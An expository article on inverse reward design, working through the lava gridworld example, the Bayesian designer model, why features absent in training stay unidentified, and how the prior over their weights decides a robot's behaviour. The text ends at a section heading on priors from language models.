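# Unseen features and latent hazards in inverse reward design

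## Inverse reward design and the lava example

Inverse reward design is a method for inferring what an artificial agent's designer wants, using the reward function the designer wrote. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, and the agent acts to get the highest total it can. Most planning and learning systems take that function as the complete definition of the task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating it as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer wrote the function with a particular environment in mind, and presumably it produced good behaviour there. The agent can use this to work out which other reward functions the designer might equally well have meant, and can act cautiously where those functions assign different rewards.

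Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story. Alice, an engineer, is building a robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava. The perception system has never had lava as an input, so its output there is meaningless, and the reward Rob computes from that output is arbitrary. If that reward is no lower than the reward for dirt, the highest-reward path may run straight through the lava.

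Hadfield-Menell gave a more commercial version of the example when talking to Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. A company that wants to sell tidying robots fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and hires roboticists, who adjust the rewards until the robots behave well in the warehouse. The robots then go to real homes, which will contain things the warehouse did not.

Alice's tests contained no lava, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in them as the one she wrote. She could not have discovered the missing penalty from these tests, so she has not been obviously careless.

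### Environments, features and rewards

The formal version of the story uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a horizon (the number of steps the agent has). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Without the reward function, a Markov decision process describes only how a world works. The training and deployment environments are both worlds in this sense. Alice writes and tests her reward function for the training environment, and Rob later acts in the deployment environment.

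A feature is a measurable property of a state or a path, such as the number of grass cells a path crosses. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give examples from driving, such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. A weight is a number that measures how good or bad one unit of a feature is, and a linear reward is the sum of each feature times its weight. A feature count is the total of a feature along a path, or its expected total under a policy.

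Suppose Rob has two routes to the target. The long one crosses ten dirt cells and no grass, and the shortcut crosses two dirt cells and four grass cells. With a weight of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, the long route totals −10 and the shortcut −14, so Rob should take the long route. If the weight for grass is −1.5 instead, the shortcut totals −8 and is the better route. Only the routes' feature counts matter here. Abbeel and Ng show that when the reward is linear, a policy's expected feature counts likewise determine its expected total reward. Partly for that reason, linear rewards remain a common simplification in work that infers rewards, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes.

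The function Alice wrote is the proxy reward. The true reward is the function that expresses what she wants everywhere, including on lava. She has never written it down and very likely could not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly, and Abbeel and Ng admitted that they could drive competently but did not trust themselves to specify a reward function for driving well. Designers instead use trial and error. They write a simple function, train the agent, watch what it does and edit the function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng reported this habit in 2004, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes much the same loop.

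### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who were interested in evolution, made the choice of a reward function a formal problem in its own right in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* In their framework, a fitness function scores an agent's whole history, and the best reward function is the one that leads the agent, as it learns, to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments.

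That function need not resemble fitness, and a learner with limited abilities can do better when it doesn't. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose only while it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based function included a penalty for thirst.

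Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep this structure but put the limits on the designer. Their reward design problem has four parts: the true reward, the training environment, a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and an agent model, which gives the probability that the agent takes each path given a proxy. The designer tries to pick a proxy that leads to behaviour with a high true reward. In this version, the proxy differs from the true reward because people make mistakes. *MLREF* (2026) and *RDA* (2026) still use versions of this forward problem to define the task for systems that write reward functions automatically.

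In the inverse problem, the agent is given the proxy, the training environment, the set of possible proxies and the agent model, and has to infer the true reward. Many true rewards could have led a designer to the same proxy, so the agent cannot expect a single answer. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to possible true rewards before it observes the proxy, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities it gives them afterwards.

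### How the inference works

To get from one to the other, the agent needs a model of how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to pick a proxy the better it works in the training environment, where "better" means better by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp( β × w·φ(w̃) )

Here w̃ stands for the weights of the proxy, w for the weights of a possible true reward, and M for the training environment. φ(w̃) is the list of expected feature counts when the agent pursues the proxy in M. w·φ(w̃) multiplies each count by its true weight and adds the results, which gives the expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the designer's rationality, meaning how reliably the designer picks a proxy that works well.

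The two routes show what β does. Let the true weights be −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and let Alice choose between two proxies: one has exactly these weights, and the other changes grass to −1.5. An agent that always takes its best path goes the long way under the first proxy, for a true reward of −10, and takes the shortcut under the second, for −14, a difference of 4. With β at 0, Alice picks either proxy with equal probability. With β at 0.5 she is about 7 times as likely to pick the first, and with β at 1 about 55 times. If a third proxy put grass at −10, the agent would also go the long way, so Alice would be exactly as likely to pick it as the first. Her choice depends on the behaviour each proxy produces in the training environment, not on how close its weights are to the true ones.

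The exponential form is a standard model of imperfect choice in economics and psychology. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also derives it by assuming only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β.

Bayes' rule then turns the designer model around:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ [ exp( β × w·φ(w̃) ) / Z(w) ] × P(w)

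P(w) is the prior. Z(w) is the normalizer, the sum of exp( β × w·φ(v) ) over every proxy v the designer could have written (an integral, if the weights vary continuously). Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the proxies add up to one for each candidate true reward.

Rob's inference can depend entirely on the normalizer. Suppose he starts by considering two possible true rewards equally probable, one with grass at −3 and one with grass at −1.5, and Alice writes the proxy that sends the robot the long way round. That route crosses no grass, so its true reward is −10 under both candidates. The numerator is therefore the same for both and gives Rob no evidence by itself. The normalizer also includes the proxy that leads to the shortcut, which would have been a worse choice for Alice if grass is −3 and a better one if grass is −1.5. With β at 0.5, the probability that Alice writes the proxy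 she did is 88% in the first case and 27% in the second. Rob's posterior probability that grass is −3 is therefore about 77%, up from 50%.

It also takes the most computation. To find φ(v) for a proxy v, the agent has to work out how it would have behaved in the training environment under v, which means solving a separate planning problem for every proxy. Four features with ten possible values for each weight make 10,000 proxies, and each extra feature multiplies the number by ten. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) explain in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that an agent can store the resulting paths and reuse them for each candidate true reward. Even so, they cut the number of candidates from a million to ten thousand to run the exact calculation with every candidate true reward also available as a proxy.

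Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first sums over a limited sample of proxies. The second sums over the paths possible in the training environment instead of over proxies, which makes the method very similar to an older one.

### Two relatives

That older method is inverse reinforcement learning, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Someone demonstrates the task, and the agent looks for a reward that would explain the demonstration. Inverse reward design uses the weights that a person wrote down as its data, rather than a demonstration. It considers behaviour only when the agent works out what those weights would make it do in the training environment.

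The second approximation makes inverse reward design almost the same as inverse reinforcement learning. The agent plans with the proxy reward in the training environment, records the feature counts, and treats them as if an expert had supplied β demonstrations with those counts. More trust in the designer means a larger β, and so more imagined demonstrations. The two methods also share a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy, in which many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

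Jeon and colleagues describe both demonstrations and proxy rewards with a single scheme, in which a person picks roughly the best option from a set. For a demonstration, the set contains all the paths the person could have taken, and for a proxy, it contains all the reward functions the person could have written. When the options are sentences, the scheme is equivalent to a standard model of how people interpret language.

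Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this kind of inference to the way people interpret language. Someone who hears that "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Linguists call this pragmatic interpretation. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives a numerical example. A speaker wants to single out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". Literally, the word fits both blue objects equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle would more likely have said "circle", which fits only one object, so the listener should favour the square. In the model, the square gets a probability of 60% and the circle 40%. Rob reasoned the same way about grass. If Alice hardly minded grass, she would more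 likely have written a reward that led across it.

### Lavaland

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the story into a simulation called Lavaland. It is a gridworld, a map of square cells where the robot moves one cell north, south, east or west at a time. Each cell is one of four terrains: target, dirt, grass or lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass and lava.

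The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps, which stand for the deployment environment, are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass is unchanged. The maps come from a random generator that favours layouts in which neighbouring cells match. It also penalises departures from the intended shares, so that each test map has a similar amount of lava. The failure rate is the fraction of runs in which the robot enters a lava cell, and the baseline is a robot that takes the proxy literally.

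The lava example has four versions. In the simplest, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, although no training map contains lava. In the second, the robot has two sensors that agree on every terrain in training but disagree on lava, which one registers as grass and the other as the target. The other two are harder because the robot has no lava feature and gets only raw measurements for each cell.

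No human designer took part in any version of the experiment. The experimenters drew the proxy reward at random in the first two versions and fixed the values of the three safe terrains themselves in the harder two.

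## Why the training environment says nothing about an absent feature

In the simplest version of Lavaland, Rob has a feature that counts lava cells, but no training map contains any lava. From the reward function Alice wrote, Rob infers a posterior for the weights of dirt, grass and lava. The posterior for dirt and grass will usually differ from the prior, but the posterior for lava will be identical to the prior unless the prior links lava's weight to the others.

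### How the lava weight cancels

The true reward of a path can be split into a part from lava and a part from everything else:

w·φ(v) = w_safe·φ_safe(v) + w_lava × φ_lava(v)

Here v is any proxy Alice could have written, and φ_lava(v) is the number of lava cells Rob would cross under v in the training environment. That environment has no lava, so φ_lava(v) is zero for every v, and the last term is zero for any value of w_lava.

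The designer model uses the true weights in two places: the numerator, for the proxy Alice wrote, and the normalizer Z(w), for all the proxies she could have written. In both places w_lava is multiplied by zero. The likelihood, meaning the probability that Alice writes her proxy given a candidate true reward, therefore depends only on the safe weights. If we call it L(w_safe), Bayes' rule becomes

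P(w_safe, w_lava | w̃, M) ∝ L(w_safe) × P(w_safe, w_lava)

If the prior treats the weights as independent, the last factor is P(w_safe) × P(w_lava). Summing over all values of w_safe then leaves

P(w_lava | w̃, M) = P(w_lava)

The posterior equals the prior, so if Rob began by thinking that lava was as likely to be good as bad, he still thinks so. A more reliable designer would not help, because a larger β would still be multiplying zero. A thousand more maps of dirt and grass would not help either.

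Statisticians call a parameter like this nonidentifiable. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the general rule: if the likelihood does not depend on a parameter, then once the other parameters are known, the data add no information about that parameter beyond the prior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this result. They want the robot to be uncertain where it has no evidence, as with lava. A method that returned a single best guess would leave lava's weight at its starting value, and nothing would distinguish that weight from those supported by evidence.

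Robots that learn from demonstrations have a similar problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether distance from the laptop is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. The paper gives each feature its own β, and when that β is close to zero, any weight for the feature fits the demonstrations equally well. A feature count of zero, as with lava, has the same effect. The paper's method looks for neglected features among those that vary a lot between demonstrations, so it would miss lava, whose count would be zero every time.

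### When the lava was there and the robot avoided it

Things change if the training map does contain lava, though perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose that β is 1 and that the proxies available to Alice lead to three different paths, with equally many proxies leading to each:

- Path A crosses 5 dirt cells.
- Path B crosses 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells.
- Path C crosses 6 dirt cells and 1 lava cell.

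The true weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, so A totals −5, B totals −8, and C totals −6 plus the weight of lava. Alice writes a proxy that leads to A.

If path C did not exist, the probability of this choice would be e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸), or 0.953, and the weight of lava would not come into it. With path C, the normalizer gains a third term, e to the power of (−6 + w_lava), and the probability now depends on lava:

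| True weight of lava | Probability of Alice's choice without path C | Probability with path C |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.953 | 0.705 |
| +10 | 0.953 | 0.0001 |

Suppose Rob starts with a probability of one third for each of the three weights. Without path C, these probabilities don't change. With it, his posterior is about 57% for −10, 43% for 0 and less than 0.01% for +10. He can be nearly certain that Alice does not love lava, but he has hardly any evidence about whether lava is harmless or will destroy him.

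This is because path C has one more dirt cell than path A, so a sensible designer would usually avoid it even if lava carried no penalty. Once lava is bad enough to make C's term in the normalizer negligible, making it worse has no further effect, so a weight of −1,000 gives the same 0.953 as a weight of −10. To find out that lava is worse than about −50, Rob would need a map on which the best path under Alice's proxy crosses 50 extra dirt cells to avoid a single cell of lava.

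### Unidentified directions

An absent feature is one example of an unidentified direction, which is a change of weights that adds the same amount to the value of every path in the training environment. If that amount is c, the change multiplies the numerator of the likelihood and every term of the normalizer by e^(βc), so the likelihood stays the same.

For absent lava, c is zero, but the same result holds for other values of c. Paths A, B and C all end at the target, so raising the target's weight by 10 adds 10 to the reward of each, and the probabilities in the table do not change. A feature that every path has equally is therefore as uninformative as one that no path has.

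The second version of Lavaland contains a less obvious unidentified direction. Rob has six features there, since each of his two sensors reports grass, dirt and target separately. In training the sensors always agree, so a grass cell adds 1 to both grass counts. If we add 1 to the first sensor's grass weight and subtract 1 from the second's, the reward of every training path therefore stays the same. Rob can learn the sum of the two weights, but he gets no evidence about how to divide it between the sensors.

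The division matters as soon as he meets lava, which the first sensor registers as grass and the second as the target. Suppose Rob has learned that the grass weights sum to −3 and the target weights to +10. If all the weight belongs on the first sensor, a lava cell is worth −3, and if it all belongs on the second, a lava cell is worth +10. Had Alice's proxy used only the second sensor, a robot that took it literally would head for the lava as if it were the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same weights placed on the first sensor are just as likely to be what she meant. (Strictly, they are equally likely only if the prior does not favour one sensor over the other.)

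Rob does learn something about each sensor's weight. Suppose his prior for each of the two target weights is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. When he learns that the weights sum to 10, his estimate of each moves to 5, and the standard deviation shrinks to about 7. But he learns nothing about the difference between the weights, so its posterior equals its prior, with a standard deviation of about 14.

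Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give formal tests for this kind of gap in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which covers when an observer can recover a linear reward from two experts acting in different environments. Their theorem assumes that the features are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted combination of them is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero. A lava feature that is always zero breaks that assumption, as do two sensors that always agree. Recovery also requires a condition on how the two environments differ. Even when both conditions hold, the observer can recover the reward only up to an added constant if some combination of the features has the same nonzero value everywhere.

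*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a related condition for experts who act under safety constraints. The condition determines the reward of each state and action in the environment, but not the weight of a feature absent from all those states, because changing that weight would leave their rewards the same.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that richer kinds of evidence do not fill the gap if they all come from the same training environment. Even if an observer knows the exact total reward of every path that is possible there, the rewards of steps that cannot occur there remain completely unconstrained. The same holds for an observer who gets unlimited comparisons between possible paths.

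Skalse and colleagues add that this ambiguity often does no harm, since reward functions that cannot be told apart may all lead to the same behaviour. A wrong weight on lava, for example, is harmless in a world without lava. But they conclude that nothing can be guaranteed when the agent moves to an environment with very different reachable states, and that the learned reward will then depend mostly on the assumptions built into the learning method. In inverse reward design, the learned weight of an absent feature therefore depends mostly on the prior.

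### A penalty the designer did write

Now suppose Alice is more careful and gives lava a weight of −100, even though her test maps contain none. Rob's inference ignores this number. He would behave identically in training whether she wrote −100 or +100, so φ(w̃) is the same, and therefore so is the posterior.

This follows from the principle behind the method, that a proxy is evidence only through the behaviour it produces in training. Mindermann and colleagues used the same principle to recover a true reward with hundreds of interaction terms from questions about simple linear rewards. But it gives a bad result for Alice's lava penalty. She foresaw the danger and wrote a penalty for it, yet Rob is no better informed than if she had forgotten to.

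The obvious repair is to change what counts as the training environment. Alice must have had some place with lava in mind when she wrote −100, and Rob could include it. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, give a form of the inference for several environments, which multiplies the likelihoods together:

P(w | w̃, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ | w, Mₙ) × P(w)

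Any environment without lava contributes a likelihood factor that does not depend on lava's weight. Including one environment with lava, real or imagined, is enough to make the likelihood depend on that weight.

This only partly recovers the penalty. If the imagined map is the one with paths A, B and C, Rob can rule out +10 but cannot tell −10 from −1,000, as the table above shows. To infer a penalty near −100 from Alice's proxy, he has to imagine a map on which avoiding the lava takes about a hundred extra dirt cells.

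Suppose Alice never thought about lava and left its weight at zero. If Rob assumes that she had maps with lava in mind, he will take the zero to mean that she judged lava harmless, which is close to the mistake that inverse reward design was meant to prevent.

Ratner and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of maps matters. They mainly studied whether designers do better by writing a separate reward for each environment, but in one experiment with 80 participants they also varied how many reward functions led to the desired path on each map. Maps with few such functions were more informative, and the rewards inferred from them gave lower regret (the true reward lost by not taking the best path) on new maps. A map without lava is an extreme case of an uninformative map, since every possible lava weight leads to the desired path.

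### Priors that link the weights

The result that the posterior equals the prior depends on the weights being independent in the prior. If the prior links them, evidence about the grass weight can change the probabilities for the lava weight. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain more generally in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that data can be informative about a nonidentified parameter when the prior makes it depend on an identified one.

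A common way to link the weights is to require their squares to add up to a constant. This fixes their scale in advance, which is possible because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which path is best. Suppose the constant is 25 and the weight of dirt is −1. If Rob learns that grass is −3, the square of lava's weight must be 25 − 1 − 9 = 15, so lava is either about −3.9 or about +3.9. If he learns instead that grass is −4.5, lava is about −1.9 or +1.9, so the more Alice dislikes grass, the less lava can matter in either direction.

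Rob has observed only how Alice feels about grass, so this conclusion about lava depends on the assumption that the weight vector has a fixed length. Even with that assumption, the evidence limits the size of lava's weight but not its sign, which is what Rob most needs to know. If the prior instead let each weight vary independently and uniformly between fixed limits, Rob could infer nothing about lava's weight from the evidence about grass.

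The choice of prior was an open question from the start. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked how to choose it, while granting that there would be no universal answer.

### Approximating the normalizer

Z(w) is easy to confuse with the normalizer in Bayes' rule, as the same reviewer did at first. The normalizer in Bayes' rule sums over possible true rewards and makes the posterior add up to one. It is the same for every candidate, so Rob can leave it out when he compares them. He has to include Z(w), which sums over possible proxies, because it differs from candidate to candidate.

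In the first of their two approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add the candidate true reward itself, treated as if it were a proxy, to the sampled proxies v₁, v₂ and so on:

Ẑ(w) = exp( β × w·φ(w) ) + Σ exp( β × w·φ(vᵢ) )

(The paper prints the first term without the exponential, apparently by mistake.) It reports only that adding the candidate helped in practice, but the example with three paths suggests why. If lava is worth +10 under the candidate and the sample happens to contain only proxies that lead to A and B, the estimated probability of Alice's choice is 0.953 when it should be 0.0001, because the sum has no term for path C. A robot that pursued the candidate reward would take path C, so adding the candidate to the sum restores the missing term and brings the estimate back to about 0.0001.

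The proxies must also come from a limited range. If their weights could be any numbers, the sum over proxies would be infinite, because every proxy adds something positive. Ratner and colleagues assume fixed limits on each proxy weight and average over random draws from that range.

In the second approximation, the sum runs over paths instead of proxies:

Z(w) = [ ∫ exp( w·φ(ξ) ) dξ ]^β

Here ξ stands for a path. This is the normalizer of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a version of the older method in which a demonstrator takes better paths with exponentially higher probability. The whole likelihood is the probability of one demonstration with the proxy's feature counts, raised to the power of β. This equals the probability of β independent imaginary demonstrations that all have those counts.

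If A, B and C are the only paths and β is 1, the approximation gives the same numbers as the exact calculation. With a larger β, the results differ. Suppose β is 10, and compare a lava weight of −10 with a lava weight of 0. In the exact calculation, a designer this reliable would almost certainly choose a proxy that leads to A in either case, so the choice of A barely changes the odds between the two weights. In the approximation, Rob imagines ten demonstrations of path A by a less reliable demonstrator, who would take path C about a quarter of the time if lava were worth 0. These demonstrations favour −10 over 0 by about 20 to 1. The approximation errs on the safe side in this example, but it makes Rob much more confident than the exact calculation warrants.

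The methods can also differ in which features they treat as absent. In the exact calculation, lava's weight drops out if no available proxy leads Rob across lava. In the path-based approximation, it drops out only if no possible path crosses lava. If a training map contains lava that none of Alice's proxies would send Rob over, only the path-based approximation treats his avoiding it as evidence. If the map has no lava, the weight cancels under both approximations, provided that the one that samples proxies uses the same sample for every candidate. With a fresh sample each time, two candidates that differ only in lava's weight could get different scores by chance.

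### Shifting the features

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding the same list of numbers φ₀ to the feature counts of every path in the training environment does not change the posterior. This holds for both the exact inference and the maximum-entropy version. For example, a faulty sensor that reports three extra lava cells on every path would not affect the posterior.

Under any proxy v, the shift adds v·φ₀ to the value of every path. The best path is still the best, so Rob behaves as before, and his feature counts go from φ(v) to φ(v) + φ₀. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the normalizer by exp( β × w·φ₀ ), so the factor comes outside the sum and cancels. In the maximum-entropy version, each path's term gains a factor of exp( w·φ₀ ), which comes outside the integral. Raising it to the power of β gives exp( β × w·φ₀ ), which cancels the factor in the numerator.

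Without the normalizer, the faulty sensor would badly distort the inference. The numerator alone is larger for any candidate that raises the value of the path Rob took, even if that candidate raises the value of every other path equally. If β is 1 and the map has no lava but the sensor reports three lava cells on every path, the numerator for a lava weight of +10 would be e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times the numerator for a weight of 0.

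## How the prior over lava's weight decides behaviour

The training maps give Rob no evidence about lava, but he still has to choose a route when he meets some. If he maximises expected reward, he averages each route's total reward over the candidate true rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and takes the route with the highest average. His choice then depends on the prior for lava's weight only through its mean.

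This follows from the way linear rewards average:

E[ w·φ(ξ) ] = E[w]·φ(ξ)

Rob knows the feature counts φ(ξ) of each route ξ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so he can replace the posterior with the mean of each weight and still rank the routes by expected reward in the same order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point this out in an appendix, and object that planning this way ignores the uncertainty they had worked to obtain. When the prior treats the weights as independent, lava's posterior equals its prior, so its posterior mean is the prior mean.

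*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves a more general version. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy under each candidate reward, and averages the shortfalls. The best policy's reward under each candidate doesn't depend on which policy the agent picks, so the agent can minimise the average shortfall by planning with the average reward. This holds for any weighting of the candidates, and also when the agent must keep some cost within a budget.

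### A detour around one cell of lava

Suppose Rob is certain that dirt costs 1 per cell, and he has two routes to the target:

- The short route crosses 4 dirt cells and 1 lava cell.
- The long route crosses 9 dirt cells.

Both routes end at the target, so its reward doesn't affect which is better. Without that reward, the short route totals −4 plus the weight of lava, and the long route totals −9. Crossing the lava therefore earns more reward if lava's weight is above −5.

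If Rob's prior for lava is a normal distribution with mean 0, the short route has an expected total of −4, and he crosses. This is true however wide the prior is. With a standard deviation of 5, there is a 16% chance that lava's weight is below −5 and that crossing was the worse choice. He accepts that risk, and he would accept a larger one:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Chance that crossing is the worse choice | Average loss from crossing | Average gain from crossing |
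|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.0001% | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 31% | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 50 | 46% | 17.5 | 22.5 |

The loss column counts only the cases in which the long route would have been better, and the gain column counts only the others. Both columns are averages over all cases. A wider prior makes both terrible and wonderful lava more probable. The gain exceeds the loss by 5 in every row because the expected totals of the two routes always differ by 5.

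Rob has no reason to find the idea of wonderful lava absurd, as a person would. For all Rob can tell, the strange terrain might be a magic carpet that takes the robot straight to the gold. In the 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that an agent planning in expectation in effect assumes that states the designer never considered are worth their prior value.

### Choosing the mean

If the prior mean is below −5, Rob takes the long route. With a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 5, he does so even though there is a 42% chance that crossing would have been better.

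The prior's mean sets how many extra dirt cells Rob will cross to avoid one cell of lava. A mean of −6 protects him in this example, but not on a map where crossing the lava saves him 7 dirt cells. He will accept a detour of a hundred cells only if the mean is below −100.

Although a mean of 0 is a natural default, it makes Rob expect lava to be better than dirt, which has a reward of −1. Given two routes of nine cells each, he would pick the one with lava in it.

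The meaning of a 0 weight also depends on how Alice writes the features. Suppose she gives every cell a reward of −1, whatever its terrain, and gives dirt no weight of its own. Rob's preferences about familiar terrain are unchanged, but lava with a weight of 0 is now as good as dirt. The short route totals −5 plus the weight of lava, so crossing is better only if that weight is above −4. With the same normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 5), this change in features alone raises Rob's probability that crossing is the worse choice from 16% to 21%.

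### Choosing the bounds

Another common choice is a uniform prior, which makes all weights between two limits equally likely. Its mean is the midpoint, so the limits determine what Rob does. He crosses with limits of −10 and +10, goes around with −20 and 0, and is indifferent with −10 and 0.

A uniform prior needs limits, because a uniform distribution over all numbers would not be a proper probability distribution. Lazzati and Metelli describe the usual limits as −1 and +1 for the reward of every action in every state. If Rob's weights had those limits and dirt had a weight of −1, lava could never be worse than dirt, and a detour around it would never be worthwhile.

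They also show that this prior favours some behaviours over others, although it looks uninformative. In the detour example, if lava's weight is uniform between −10 and +10, the short route is better for 75% of the possible weights. The figure is 52.5% with limits of ±100 and 100% with limits of ±5. Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that give every relevant policy the same probability, but only in the environment where the expert acted. They note that the probabilities may not be equal in other environments, and Rob meets lava only in one of those.

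Their algorithms also have to assign some reward to states the expert never visited, and that reward depends on how they model the expert. If the expert is always optimal, the demonstrated action in a visited state gets 1 and every other action there gets 0. Each action in an unvisited state gets 1 divided by the number of actions, or 0.2 with the five actions of their gridworld. Actions in unvisited states therefore get more reward than actions the expert passed over in visited ones. If the expert chooses actions with some randomness, an unvisited state gets the lowest reward the algorithm can assign. This default is much more cautious, but the caution comes from a technical fix. The algorithm takes the logarithm of how often the expert chose each action, and replaces frequencies of zero with a small positive number because zero has no logarithm.

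### Choosing the tails

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that choosing a Gaussian (normal) prior had been "lazy", and that a better prior would represent serious failures with heavy tails, which make extreme values much more probable than a normal distribution does. Filan objected that heavy tails would not help if they were symmetric. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the tails would have to be heavy on the low side only.

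Filan's objection is right for any symmetric prior with mean 0. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has much heavier tails than the normal, but its mean is still 0, so Rob crosses. The Cauchy distribution is also symmetric around 0, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and the expected reward of crossing is undefined. If Rob estimated it by averaging random samples, the average would never converge. With a Cauchy prior of scale 5, he would take the long route a quarter of the time and the short route otherwise, no matter how many samples he drew.

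A heavy tail on the low side does change Rob's behaviour. Suppose unfamiliar terrain is usually as good as dirt, with a weight of −1, but has a small probability of being a disaster, with a weight of −1,000. Rob goes around it once that probability exceeds 0.4%. He would then avoid terrain he is 99% sure is harmless, which seems sensible with a real lava field.

But nothing in the training environment supports either the 0.4% or the 1,000. If a disaster has a weight of −1,000,000, a probability of four in a million is enough. A designer who can imagine a bad enough disaster can therefore make Rob avoid anything new. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that this means adjusting the mathematics to get the desired behaviour, and suggested that changing the objective might be easier, for instance by planning for the worst plausible reward.

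The published paper says very little about this. It assumes a prior but never gives its form. In the reviews released by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked how to choose the prior and complained that the draft did not address it. The same reviewer wanted a hypercube constraint on some weights written in mathematical notation, so the draft apparently set fixed limits on each of those weights. The final version does not mention the hypercube.

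Inverse reward design requires only that the prior give some probability to a reward function close to the true one. If Rob's only features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, for example, probably no linear reward would describe Alice's wishes well. The condition is reasonable, but a prior with a mean of 0 for lava's weight and one with a mean of −100 can both meet it.

### The case for pessimism

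One argument for a prior that is heavy on the low side is that the world already suits people. They have spent a very long time arranging their surroundings, and evolution has fitted them to much of the rest. A large random change is therefore far more likely to make things worse than better, just as a random edit to a working program is more likely to break it than improve it. The possible losses are also much bigger than the possible gains. For example, a household robot can make someone's morning slightly nicer, or it can burn the house down. So a robot in a situation unlike any it knows should expect a low value and allow for a very low one.

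Filan's objection requires a reason for the asymmetry, and this gives one. Adopting it for every unseen feature raises two difficulties.

The first is that it also penalises useful novelty. Suppose Rob has a prior mean of −10 for every unfamiliar terrain, and meets twenty of them one at a time, each on a map like the one above. Nineteen are things like gravel and paving that are no worse than dirt. Going around each of these lowers his reward by 4, or 76 in total. If the twentieth has a weight of −1,000, going around it leaves him 995 better off, which far outweighs that loss. If it has a weight of −50, going around leaves him only 45 better off, and he would have done better to cross everything. Whether pessimism helps depends on how often unfamiliar things are dangerous in the deployment environment and how bad they are, neither of which Rob can infer from their unfamiliarity alone.

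The second difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. The lava is new to Rob, but it was there before he arrived, and driving over it changes very little apart from possibly damaging him. In a home, most things that were missing from the test warehouse are there because someone wanted them. The argument gives Rob a good reason not to damage or remove a rug, but little guidance on whether he may drive across it.

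A pessimistic prior can do harm when it is applied to features without this judgement. Suppose the training environment had no vases. If Rob has a feature that counts broken vases, a negative prior mean makes him careful. If the feature counts intact vases instead, the same prior mean gives him a reason to break them, because he expects each intact vase to be bad.

One could instead penalise departures from a baseline, but then someone has to choose the baseline. If the baseline is the state of the room when Rob arrived, the penalty also applies to tidying, which is his job. If it is whatever would have happened without him, the penalty discourages him from putting out a fire he did not start.

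Hadfield-Menell said in the interview that some methods for avoiding side effects try to preserve the robot's ability to undo its effects. Such a method, he said, would avoid lava if driving into it were irreversible, but not if the only problem were that the designer had left lava out of the objective.

### Priors from language models

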